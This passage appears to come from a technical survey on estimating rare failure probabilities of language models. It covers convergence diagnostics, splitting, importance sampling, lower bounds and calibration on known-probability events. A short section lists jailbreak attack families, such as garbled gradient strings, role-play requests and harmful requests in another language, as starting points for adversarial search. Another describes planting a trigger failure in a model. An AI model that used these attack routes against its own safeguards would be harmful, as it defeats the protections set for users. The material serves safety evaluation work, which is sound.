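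The starting points were probably not overdispersed in the sense that Gelman and Rubin's argument requires. Every chain began with a completion drawn from the original model, and at each later bias it started where it had ended at the previous one. Although the model's distribution includes every possible completion, ten draws from it are very likely to be ordinary, so all the chains have to reach the unusual completions from ordinary ones. Wu and Hilton's 32 chains also start with draws from p. In the two-route example, the chance that at least one of 32 such chains starts in B is about 0.03%.

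The filter is most likely to affect the tail, where many of the samples come from chains with a strong bias. Dorman and colleagues report that chains with a strong bias towards high readability scores often became stuck in repetitive text. If those chains are removed, the same range is covered by fewer samples, all from chains with weaker biases. About 7 million of the 8 million readability completions remained, and burn-in accounts for 0.8 million of the loss, so the filter probably removed only a few biases.

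Discarding sets of chains that disagree can also favour sets in which every chain makes the same mistake. Suppose each of four chains has an independent 20% chance of ending in B and otherwise ends in A. All four end in A 41% of the time, all four end in B 0.2% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 59% of the time. If the analyst discards the sets that disagree, 99.6% of the surviving sets contain only A. Disagreement is evidence of a second route, so it calls for more sampling before the analyst deletes any chains.

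Dorman and colleagues suggest using parallel tempering to free stuck chains. Chains with different biases occasionally swap their current completions, which lets a strongly biased chain escape through a weakly biased one. Swapping makes the chains dependent, so R-hat would have to compare separate sets of linked chains.

### When every chain has the same error

Roy uses a two-dimensional distribution with six modes to show that chains can pass convergence diagnostics without having converged. When two chains started in one mode and two in another, their plots clearly showed that they disagreed. When all four started in the same mode, R-hat for both coordinates fell below 1.1 within 3,000 of the 30,000 steps. Two tests for drift within a chain also detected no problem. The effective sample sizes of the four chains ranged from 412 to 469, so requiring a minimum of 400 would not have caught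 the error either.

A check by Dixit and Roy did detect the problem, because it uses the formula for the target distribution as well as the samples. The check estimates the target's normalising constant twice, first from the region the chain has visited and then by numerical integration over the whole space. The two values differed by 88%, so the chain had missed about 88% of the distribution.

Numerical integration over all of a language model's prompts or completions is impossible, but direct sampling can estimate the same constant. In the tilted two-route example, the true constant is Z = 2. A chain that misses B gives 1.1, so it misses (2 − 1.1)/2 = 45% of the tilted distribution. Direct sampling from p would reveal the difference only after drawing a case from B, which takes about 111,000 draws on average. The check is practical for moderately rare routes, but for a route with probability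 10⁻⁹ it needs as many draws as naive sampling.

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, expresses the problem as an identity. Let δᵢ be the difference between chain i's distribution and the target, represented as a vector, and let δ̄ be the average of these differences over C chains. Then

(1/C) Σ ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/C) Σ ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖².

The left-hand side is the total squared error. The first term on the right is the error that the chains share, and the second is their disagreement, which is the only part R-hat measures.

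In the tilted two-route example, the correct proportion of failures is 0.5, and a chain that misses B gives 0.09, an error of −0.41. If two of four chains mix fully and the other two miss B, the average squared error is 0.084, half of it shared by all the chains and half due to disagreement between them. If all four miss B, the average squared error doubles to 0.167 and all of it is shared, but R-hat falls from 1.16 to 1.00.

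Matsui Smola ran four chains on a mixture of two equally likely normal distributions and started every chain in the same one. All four stayed there for 20,000 steps and missed half of the target. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858.

### Why more diagnostics do not settle the question

Monitoring more quantities leaves fewer kinds of error undetected, but Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of diagnostics can certify convergence. If the list contains m averages, we can divide part of the space into m + 2 regions and move small amounts of probability between them. Keeping the m averages and the total probability unchanged imposes m + 1 linear conditions on the m + 2 amounts, so at least one nonzero change satisfies them all. A chain that starts from the altered distribution can pass every check exactly without having converged.

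The theorem concerns exact convergence, so the undetected error may be tiny, and in the proof it shrinks at every step. Matsui Smola also derives upper limits on this error, but they assume a limit on how far the starting distribution is from the target, which passing the diagnostics can't confirm. For rare failures, the experiment with trapped chains is the more serious warning because its error is large and doesn't shrink during the run.

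Complete knowledge of how a chain moves doesn't make the problem easy either. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, study the task of distinguishing a chain that is close to its target by time t from one that is still far away at time ct, where c is a constant. They prove three results:

- For a rapidly mixing chain with a given starting state, the task is hard for statistical zero knowledge (SZK), a class that includes problems of telling two distributions apart and for which researchers know no efficient general algorithm.
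- For a rapidly mixing chain without a specified start, it is coNP-hard, which makes it at least as difficult as proving that a logical formula has no solution.
- Without the assumption of rapid mixing, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient test that works for every chain, assuming the standard conjectures about these classes are true. But a particular chain may still have a structure that makes its convergence provable.

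### Choosing starting points for an adversarial search

For a numerical parameter, an analyst can spread the starting points over a wide interval. Prompts and completions have no such scale, so an adversarial search has to vary its starting points in other ways. Changing only the random seed is easiest, but if the search reaches B once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that any of 32 seeds reaches it is about 0.03%.

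Starting chains from different attack families can make the starting points more varied. One chain might begin with a garbled string from a gradient-based search, another with a role-play request and another with a harmful request in a different language. Changing the objective can also help, because a score that rates ordinary-looking requests as harmless won't guide a search towards route B. However, attacks that use the same scoring model may miss the same routes, so ten attack families don't necessarily provide ten independent chances of finding one.

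Failures from user reports or earlier tests are especially useful starting points. A chain that starts from a known failure in B shows whether the sampler can move between B and the rest of the distribution. If it can't, R-hat for route membership will be very large or infinite. This test works even when the search would never have found B.

Discovering B doesn't give its probability. Suppose four chains of 1,100 samples run on the tilted distribution, and the ones that start in B never leave. Pooling the samples gives an estimate of 4.7×10⁻⁶ if one chain starts in B, 1.2×10⁻⁵ if two do and 3.4×10⁻⁵ if three do. The true value is 10⁻⁵, so the second estimate is close only because the analyst happened to start two chains in B. Vehtari and colleagues note that, for well-separated modes, an effective sample size that accounts for differences between chains is close to the number of modes found.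 Here it would be about two, which correctly shows that the thousands of samples give almost no information about the relative size of the routes.

Verifying that a set of starts is overdispersed requires knowing how far the target distribution extends. Gelman and Rubin described ways to construct a suitable starting distribution, but Roy observes that analysts usually choose the starts ad hoc. For an adversarial search, verification would require listing every failure route with substantial probability under the tilted distribution. A new attack family can reveal that the earlier starts were too narrow by reaching an unfamiliar route, but it can't confirm that they were wide enough, because there may be a route that none of the attacks can find.

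## Testing whether independent estimates disagree by more than their stated errors

R-hat compares the paths of several Markov chains. A simpler check works for any method that returns a failure probability with a standard error. The analyst runs the method several times and tests whether the final estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain.

Let μ̂ᵣ be the estimate from run r and SEᵣ its stated standard error. Let μ̄ be the average of the R estimates, with each one weighted by 1/SEᵣ². The heterogeneity statistic is

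Q = Σ ((μ̂ᵣ − μ̄)/SEᵣ)².

If the runs are independent, share the same expected value and have roughly normal estimates with correct errors, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is then R − 1, and a much larger value indicates overdispersion. *Adaptive Multidimensional Integration* (Lepage, 2020) describes the same check for VEGAS, an importance-sampling program widely used in particle physics that adjusts its proposal after each batch of samples. Lepage compares Q for the batch estimates with the number of batches minus one.

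Suppose five runs give estimates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0 (all ×10⁻⁶), each with a standard error of 0.1×10⁻⁶. The weighted mean is 1.6×10⁻⁶, so

Q = (0.6² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 2.4²)/0.1² = 722.

With 4 degrees of freedom, Q exceeds 9.5 by chance only 5% of the time. The first four estimates alone give Q = 2 on 3 degrees of freedom. The usual formula for combining all five gives 1.6×10⁻⁶, which is far from every estimate, with an error of 0.045×10⁻⁶. An error based on the scatter between runs is 0.6×10⁻⁶, 13 times as large.

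The two-route example could produce these numbers if four searches found only route A and the fifth also found a third of route B's probability. The fifth search would then estimate 10⁻⁶ + 3×10⁻⁶ = 4×10⁻⁶. All five estimates would be below the true value of 10⁻⁵, and the outlier would be the closest to it.

### Skewed estimates and wrong errors

Q can be large because the estimates are wrong or because their stated errors are too small. If every run understates its error by a factor of three, Q averages 9(R − 1) even when the estimates are sound. An analyst can understate the errors by treating correlated samples from a Markov chain as independent.

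Skewed estimates can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose five runs of 1,000 draws use the original two-route proposal, and one happens to include a draw from B. The other four give 10⁻⁶ with an error of 3%. The run with the draw from B gives 9×10⁻⁴, with a standard error about as large. It therefore has almost no weight in the mean, which stays at 10⁻⁶, and it adds only about 1 to Q. The estimates pass the test even though one is 900 times the others.

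Lepage warns that this link between an estimate and its error also biases the weighted mean. Low estimates tend to come with small errors, so they get too much weight. A plain average of unbiased estimates is unbiased but may be very noisy.

Taking logarithms helps when estimates span orders of magnitude. The standard error of ln μ̂ is approximately the relative standard error of μ̂. In the case above, the fifth run's log estimate differs from the others by ln 900 ≈ 6.8 and has a standard error of about 1, so it adds about 46 to Q. This makes the disagreement obvious, even though the approximation is crude for an error that large.

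Logarithms also suit splitting methods, because these multiply many factors. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2018) proves that the logarithm of the estimate becomes normal as the population n grows, then uses this to prove the same for the estimate itself. If the algorithm can sample perfectly above each level, the relative standard error approaches √(−ln μ/n), or about 11% for μ = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000.

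The final estimate should still be an average on the original scale. In the version of the algorithm that replaces one member of the population at a time, with n = 10 and μ = 10⁻¹⁰, the median estimate is about 3×10⁻¹¹. Averaging the logarithms of many such estimates and converting back would give a value near that median, less than a third of the true probability.

Logarithms can't be used when runs return zero. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Weighted Ensemble that sorted unfinished outputs into bins at random, and 91% of its runs returned zero. An alternative is to resample whole runs with replacement and recalculate the plain average each time. This method doesn't use the stated errors or assume a normal distribution. For the five estimates above, it gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.0×10⁻⁶ to 2.8×10⁻⁶. Five runs are too few for a reliable interval, since about a third of the resampled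 sets leave out the outlier.

A small Q can mean that the errors are too large for the test to detect a disagreement. The random-bin runs came from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues compared seven ways of estimating how often TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, would continue a given prompt with toxic text. They ran each method with 40 random seeds. The seven averages ranged from 1.19×10⁻⁵ to 2.14×10⁻⁵, and their errors relative to a reference value from about a million direct samples ranged from 1% to 73%. However, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average for every method. Dividing the standard deviations by √40 to get standard errors gives Q ≈ 1.5 on 6 degrees of freedom, so the averages don't show that any method is more accurate than another. The standard deviations are more informative. The most consistent version of Weighted Ensemble had a standard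 deviation of 2.0×10⁻⁵, compared with 7.0×10⁻⁵ for random bins and about 2.9×10⁻⁵ for naive sampling with the same number of samples.

### Repeating a proposal and rebuilding it

Runs that share a proposal tend to miss the same regions, so four runs of 1,000 draws each from the original two-route proposal together have only a 4% chance of including any draw from B.

Rebuilding the proposal means repeating the whole search from new starting points, with new trial outputs and new tuning. If each rebuilt search finds B with probability r, the chance that at least one of R searches finds it is 1 − (1 − r)^R:

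| Chance that one search finds B | Chance that four searches reveal B | Searches needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 2,995 |

If only one search samples B adequately, the disagreement is easy to detect with Q. Suppose four searches give 1.0×10⁻⁶ with an error of 0.03×10⁻⁶, while the fifth samples both routes equally often and gives 10.0×10⁻⁶ with an error of 0.5×10⁻⁶. Q is then about 324. But the weighted mean is only 1.01×10⁻⁶, because the fifth search, the only correct one, has the largest stated absolute error and so gets about a thousandth of the weight.

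The table assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently, but shared components can make them fail together. Suppose every search uses the same scoring model, which has a 50% chance of being unable to detect B. If it can detect B, each search finds B 20% of the time. The average chance per search is still 10%, but four searches together find B only 30% of the time, and no number of searches can raise that above 50%. Rebuilding the scoring model for each search would remove this limit.

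### Apparent bias in a problem with two channels

Changing a splitting algorithm's score function changes how it explores, so comparing several score functions is one way to rebuild the search. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a splitting algorithm for random paths is unbiased for any score function and population size, but they also show that its results can still be misleading.

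In their test, a point moves randomly over a landscape with two valleys joined by an upper and a lower channel. The point starts near the bottom of the left valley, and the algorithm estimates the probability that it reaches the bottom of the right valley before falling back. Each run uses a population of 100 paths. One score function measures distance from the left valley, another measures closeness to the right valley, and a third measures horizontal position.

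With too few runs, the 95% intervals for different scores didn't overlap, even though every estimate was unbiased. Specialists call this apparent bias. The intervals overlapped after enough runs, which took up to six million in the main tests. At a lower temperature, which makes crossings rarer, six million runs were not enough.

The following results come from two million runs with each of two scores, at the highest of the three temperatures in the main tests. The percentages refer to runs with a nonzero estimate:

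| | Distance from the left valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs whose successful paths all used the upper channel | 45% | 0.08% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 2.7×10⁻⁹ | 2.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Runs whose successful paths all used the lower channel | 52% | 98% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 2.3×10⁻⁹ | 5.5×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average over all runs | 1.7×10⁻⁹ | 2.4×10⁻⁹ |

Estimates using the more stable distance score place about 70% of the probability in the upper channel. A typical run with the horizontal score misses that channel and returns about a third of the total probability. Roughly one run in 1,250 follows only the upper channel and returns an estimate more than a thousand times too high. These rare runs account for about three quarters of the average across all runs.

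In a further 2% of runs with the horizontal score, successful paths used both channels, but the average estimate was only 5.9×10⁻¹⁰, so the estimates alone would not reveal the upper channel. An analyst who recorded the channel of every successful path would have a 95% chance of discovering the upper channel within about 150 runs, compared with about 3,800 if they waited for a run that followed only that channel. For a language model, the equivalent is to examine the failures in each run as well as compare the estimates.

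Bréhier and colleagues also varied a second landscape to have either one or two paths between the valleys. With one path, all four scores they tried gave similarly stable results. With two, the horizontal score's results became much noisier. The probability was about the same in both cases, so the second path caused the noise rather than the rarity of the event.

They recommend trying several score functions and population sizes, and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. This is a useful minimum, but overlap is a weaker test than Q. If two estimates have equal standard errors and differ by three of them, their 95% intervals overlap, but Q is 4.5, above the 5% threshold of 3.8 for 1 degree of freedom. Intervals also overlap from the start if every score function leads to the same channel.

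Bréhier and colleagues favour many small runs over a few large ones because the small runs can be executed in parallel. For VEGAS, Lepage instead recommends 5 to 20 batches with as many samples as possible in each. Their advice differs partly because they combine results differently, and small batches bias Lepage's weighted mean but not a plain average. Larger populations also help detect routes. Most runs with 100 paths followed a single channel, while runs with larger populations tended to follow both.

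### What to do after a disagreement

The analyst shouldn't drop a high outlier just because the other runs agree, since it may be the only run that found an under-covered route. In the two-channel test, at the lowest temperature used in the main tests, the horizontal score gave an average estimate of 6.5×10⁻¹¹ over six million runs. Removing the 1,000 largest estimates lowers the average to 1.0×10⁻¹¹.

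The failures in the outlying run usually show why its estimate differs. They may belong to a route that the other runs missed, be harmless cases that the judge mislabelled, or have wrong weights because of a software error. Mishandled ties are a common source of errors in splitting, and coarse judge scores make ties likely. When Bréhier and colleagues deliberately mishandled tied paths in a simpler test, one faulty version underestimated a probability of 1.2×10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of nearly 100. An analyst who finds an error should correct it and repeat every run, since the low estimates may contain the same error.

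An analyst can legitimately discard estimates from early batches, as Lepage does, because the proposal has not yet adapted and may miss narrow peaks. Missing a peak makes both the estimate and its stated error much too small. The analyst can set this rule in advance because it depends on when a batch ran, not on its result.

If the outlier reveals a real route, the next step is to combine the proposals and draw fresh samples, which avoids having to decide which of the earlier runs to trust. Suppose four proposals find only A and a fifth gives A and B a probability of 0.25 each. An equal mixture of all five gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.05. With 1,000 new draws from this mixture, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 12%, compared with 900% for the original proposal.

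### A lower bound without an upper bound

An unbiased estimate that can't be negative gives a lower bound on μ, even if its standard error is worthless. Markov's inequality states that

P(μ̂ ≥ μ/δ) ≤ δ.

If the estimate exceeded μ/δ with probability greater than δ, those runs alone would push its average above μ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, μ is greater than δ·μ̂. For δ = 0.05, an estimate of 4.0×10⁻⁶ from a single run chosen in advance gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 2×10⁻⁷ on μ.

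That calculation is invalid if the analyst picks the largest of five estimates, because each one had its own chance of being far too high. The guarantee falls from 95% to 77%. Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, give a correction for taking the largest estimate, along with other ways of combining independent estimates. They developed these bounds for networks of linked random variables, where the target is the probability of a set of observations. Applied to the five estimates from the start of this section, the methods give the following 95% lower bounds:

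| Method | Calculation | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimate, corrected | 4.0×10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.95^(1/5)) | 4.1×10⁻⁸ |
| Average | 1.6×10⁻⁶ × 0.05 | 8.0×10⁻⁸ |
| Smallest estimate | 0.9×10⁻⁶ × 0.05^(1/5) | 4.9×10⁻⁷ |
| Product | (0.05 × product of the five)^(1/5) | 7.2×10⁻⁷ |

The smallest estimate gives a strong bound because it is unlikely that all five are far too high at once. The product also gives a bound because the estimates are independent and unbiased, so its expected value is μ⁵. Both bounds drop to zero if any run returns zero, whereas the average still gives a positive bound. At this confidence level, the corrected maximum never improves on the average by more than about 3%. Choosing the method after seeing the results requires another correction.

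These bounds remain valid when the proposal can't reach some failures, because the expected estimate is then below μ. They don't automatically apply to the ratio estimates from Wu and Hilton's Markov chains, which can be biased upwards in a finite run. Gogate and colleagues also stress that their bounds don't guarantee any relative error, so the true value may be far higher than the bound.

Agreement between runs gives no matching upper bound. Markov's inequality limits how often an estimate can be far above its average, but an unbiased estimate can be far below its average almost every time, as it is in 99% of runs in the two-route example. If 29 independently rebuilt searches all miss B, we can conclude only that each search has less than about a 10% chance of finding it. That chance depends on the search and need not be related to how often B occurs in ordinary use. An upper bound therefore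 has to come from other evidence, such as failures observed under p.

Agreement is stronger evidence when at least one proposal provably covers every important region. Bai and colleagues estimated the probability that a ten-step random walk would rise above a threshold, a problem with ten known dominating points. They built ten proposals, the first aimed at the most probable point, the second at the two most probable, and so on up to all ten. In the rarest case, the estimates lay between 9.0×10⁻⁸ and 9.9×10⁻⁸, which with their stated errors gives Q ≈ 4.4 on 9 degrees of freedom. This agreement supports the simpler proposals because the last one covers the entire failure region.

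## Testing the method on events whose probability is known

Searches can give similar estimates even though they have all missed the same failure route. Testing the method on an event with a known probability can expose that error. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the method returns 10⁻⁶, it has missed 90% of the probability, even if its diagnostics show no problem. Known-value calibration runs the method on many such events and measures the errors. Because this tests the method rather than the particular estimate an analyst cares about, its usefulness depends on how closely the test events resemble the target event.

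### Where known values come from

The simplest way to get a known probability is brute force, which means counting failures among draws from the original distribution p, using far more model calls than the method will get. Wu and Hilton ran each of three small language models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight input distributions. They then gave each estimator about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for naive sampling to find the events they had chosen.

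An analyst can also plant a failure and set its frequency. Suppose the inputs are random hexadecimal strings, and a rule wrapped around the model produces a failure whenever the first six characters are a3f09c. The failure probability is 16⁻⁶, or 6.0×10⁻⁸. This rule gives a search no guidance, because a string with five of the six characters right behaves like any other. Training the model itself to fail on a trigger gives a gradient-based search more information, but the model may not fail every time. The failure probability is then the trigger's probability times the failure rate on inputs that contain it, and counting can measure that rate with few samples. The analyst can test the two-route example by planting two failures of chosen sizes, one easy to find and one hard.

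Easier versions of the target event can also serve as test cases. Yang and colleagues scored text with a simple profanity classifier and counted an output as a failure when its score passed a cutoff. For ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the failure probability is 28% at a cutoff of 0.1 and 8.6×10⁻⁵ at a cutoff of 0.999. Cutoffs in between give events of intermediate rarity. However, results at low cutoffs may not hold at high ones. Ten-token outputs fail about four times as often as fifty-token outputs at the 0.1 cutoff, but about one-seventeenth as often at 0.999.

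### A formula for the chance that a token appears

Some events have a formula that gives their probability far more precisely than counting does. Yang and colleagues use one for the event that a chosen token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so

1{v appears} = Σ 1{y_ℓ = v} · 1{v is not among y₁…y_{ℓ−1}}, for ℓ = 1 to L,

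where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Given the tokens before position ℓ, the model picks v next with probability p(v | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}), a number it computes anyway while generating. Putting this probability in place of 1{y_ℓ = v} leaves the average unchanged, and therefore

μ = E[ Σ p(v | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) · 1{v is not among y₁…y_{ℓ−1}} ].

The average is over ordinary outputs from the original model. The second factor stops the sum once v has appeared. Without it, the formula would give the expected number of appearances, which is larger than μ when v tends to repeat.

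Take outputs of two tokens. The model starts with v with probability 10⁻⁶, with "the" with probability 0.9, and otherwise with "a".

| First token | Its probability | Chance that v comes second | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.9 | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ + 2×10⁻⁶ = 3×10⁻⁶ |
| "a" | about 0.1 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ + 1.2×10⁻⁵ = 1.3×10⁻⁵ |
| v | 10⁻⁶ | not needed | 10⁻⁶ |

The average is 0.9 × 3×10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1.3×10⁻⁵ = 4×10⁻⁶. Every output contributes a positive amount, whether or not v appears in it, and the standard deviation is three quarters of the mean. About 56 outputs are therefore enough for 10% accuracy, compared with 25 million for counting.

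The same outputs can be used for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 outputs per setting, Yang and colleagues obtained a reference of 3.97×10⁻⁹ for their rarest fifty-token event on GPT-2 Small, with an estimated relative standard error of 0.74%. The formula helps less with events that require three tokens, because it replaces only the last draw and the first two tokens still have to turn up by chance. The relative standard errors for the rarest of these events were 7% to 9%.

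A reference from this formula can itself be too low if the sample misses a rare opening that leads to v. Suppose some opening has probability 10⁻⁸ and makes v almost certain to follow. It adds 10⁻⁸ to μ, but a million outputs have only about a 1% chance of including it. If the sample missed it, the reference would be 4×10⁻⁹ when the true value was 1.4×10⁻⁸, and its standard error would still be under 1%. There is no sign that this happened, but several of the test tokens, such as ThumbnailImage and soDeliveryDate, look like fragments of web-page code, which probably cluster in unusual passages.

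### Noise in the reference values

Counting failures leaves much larger errors. The table gives the expected number of failures and the resulting relative standard error for some of the rarest references researchers have used.

| Reference | Failure probability | Expected failures | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, 4.3 billion inputs | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |
| Angell and colleagues, 10,000 outputs per request | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 100% |
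| Liu and colleagues, about a million outputs | about 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 12 | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues, profanity classifier, 512,000 outputs | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 44 | 15% |

At μ = 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of containing no failures. If it contains exactly one, the 95% interval for μ runs from 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 5.6×10⁻⁴. This range spans more than two orders of magnitude, so almost any estimate within it would seem to agree with the sample.

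The noise can also make a good method look biased. A request with μ = 2×10⁻⁵ has about an 18% chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 outputs. Its reference is then at least 10⁻⁴, so a correct estimate would look at least five times too low. Choosing the test events by their references has a similar effect. Wu and Hilton took tokens whose counted probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so each had appeared at least five times in 2³² inputs. A token with a true probability of 5×10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of appearing that often, and its reference would then be more than twice its true probability.

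The same caution applies to the seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared. The reference is uncertain by about 29%, so the smallest error they reported, 1%, is partly luck.

### Scoring an estimate

To compare methods, an analyst has to score each estimate against the known value. The obvious score is the squared relative error, (μ̂/μ − 1)². It can never exceed 1 for an underestimate, even an estimate of zero, but it has no limit for an overestimate. Yang and colleagues found that this asymmetry can reverse a comparison. Among the tokens they plotted, one with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ had the worst estimates, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet it showed the largest improvement over naive sampling in mean squared relative error.

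For example, a typical run with the original two-route proposal returns a tenth of the true value and scores 0.81. About one run in a hundred returns ninety times the true value and scores roughly 7,900. The long-run average score is 81, but a test with 100 repetitions has a 37% chance of including no overestimates, in which case the average is 0.81. A naive sampler that always returned zero would score 1, so the importance sampler would then seem slightly better.

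Yang and colleagues instead use the absolute log error, |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, which is the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the true probability. They report its 95th percentile over repeated estimates and treat the error of a zero estimate as infinite. A 95th percentile of 1 means that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

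μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1,

which penalises underestimates more heavily and is infinite at zero. Parulekar and Liu generalise it to a shifted-power loss:

B = ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂.

The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates when the exponent α is above 1.5, and overestimates more when α is below 1.5. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 2 and no shift, the integral is the Itakura–Saito loss. Multiplying each event's loss by μ^(α−2) allows comparison between events of different rarity, and further weight can be added for the rarest.

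The table scores five estimates under each rule. The shifted-power column uses α = 1.5 and ε = μ/10,000, with the weighting just described.

| Estimate divided by truth | Squared relative error | Absolute log error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 196 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 2 | 94 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9,801 | 2 | 3.6 | 16 |

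The Itakura–Saito and shifted-power losses are proper scoring rules, meaning that analysts get the best expected score by reporting the value they actually expect, but squared log error is not. If an analyst thinks μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴, the best report under a proper rule is the mean, about 5×10⁻⁵, which is also the right number for predicting how many failures a deployment will produce. Under squared log error, the best report is 10⁻⁵, which predicts about a fifth as many failures.

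A factor-of-ten standard can also pass a proposal that misses routes carrying most of the failure probability. The original two-route proposal, which loses 90% of the failure probability in nearly every run, narrowly fails with a 95th-percentile log error of about 1.02, but a proposal that always lost 85% would pass. An analyst worried about missed routes should therefore also report the typical signed error, which distinguishes a method that is usually too low from one that scatters evenly.

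### How the methods performed

Wu and Hilton tested up to 256 tokens for each model and input distribution. They compared their two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS (independent tokens) and MHIS (Markov chains), with two methods that extrapolate from internal activations on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss, where lower is better. The constant is the best single estimate for all tokens and represents naive sampling.

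| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on every model. The best score on the largest model, 1.48, still corresponds to a single estimate that is too low by a factor of 3.8 or too high by a factor of 11.

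These scores describe corrected estimates. Because many raw estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton passed the output x of most methods, including ITGIS and MHIS, through a fitted curve, ax^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known values, separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens. A method that always lost 90% of the probability would not be penalised, because the fit would set a = 10. The constant b likewise replaces a zero with a reasonable guess. The ranking therefore shows how informative each method's output is about μ, and an analyst who uses the raw output directly may get much worse estimates. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody can fit such a curve in deployment, because the true values are unknown.

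Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS, their splitting method for activations, on the same kind of task, and the best method depended on the scoring rule. When the rule weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat the strongest competing method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates heavily, QLD could win because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu see this as a reason to match the estimator to its use. A tendency to overestimate is a safeguard only if it persists on events outside the test.

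Angell and colleagues worked with larger models and a more realistic kind of failure. Using 313 harmful requests and five safety-tuned models, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs per request with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. The two estimates were close for most requests. Across their experiments, they report matching the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

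This comparison is good evidence for the more common failures but weak evidence near 10⁻⁴, where the reference probability is based on a single harmful output. Below that, most reference probabilities are zero. Only 27% of the requests produced any harmful output in 10,000 samples from Phi-4, and only 18% did for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison can't check the size of the estimates for requests that produced none, which most need importance sampling.

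Yang and colleagues tested the rarest events. Their 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters) were 246 single-token events, 63 profanity thresholds and ten events that required three tokens. For each single-token event, they trained a proposal on 38,400 outputs, froze it, and drew 64,000 fresh outputs to measure how repeated estimates behaved.

For the 60 GPT-2 token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 draws had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. For fifty-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 draws to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the known probability, while naive sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the method used about 1/950 as much compute as naive sampling. It needed fewer draws in 230 of 235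 single-token comparisons and in 44 of 47 comparisons with the profanity classifier. Naive sampling was more efficient for common events. At a probability of 2.6×10⁻³, the method used about 60 times as much compute because of training.

These results are stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs, because a proposal that missed a large share of an event would have produced estimates that differed from the reference. But each event had only one trained proposal per method, so repeated estimates of an event test each method's search only once.

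### Checking the error bars

Calibration can also test whether a method's intervals achieve their stated coverage. The analyst computes a 95% interval for each test event and counts how many contain the known probability.

If 95% intervals for 60 events all contain the known values, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three. A 95% interval should miss no more than 5% of the time, so 60 events without a miss are just enough to support the claim. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 events without a miss. The events must also be separate tests. Sixty estimates from one proposal all omit whatever failures that proposal didn't cover, and sixty reference values computed from the same outputs share their sampling error.

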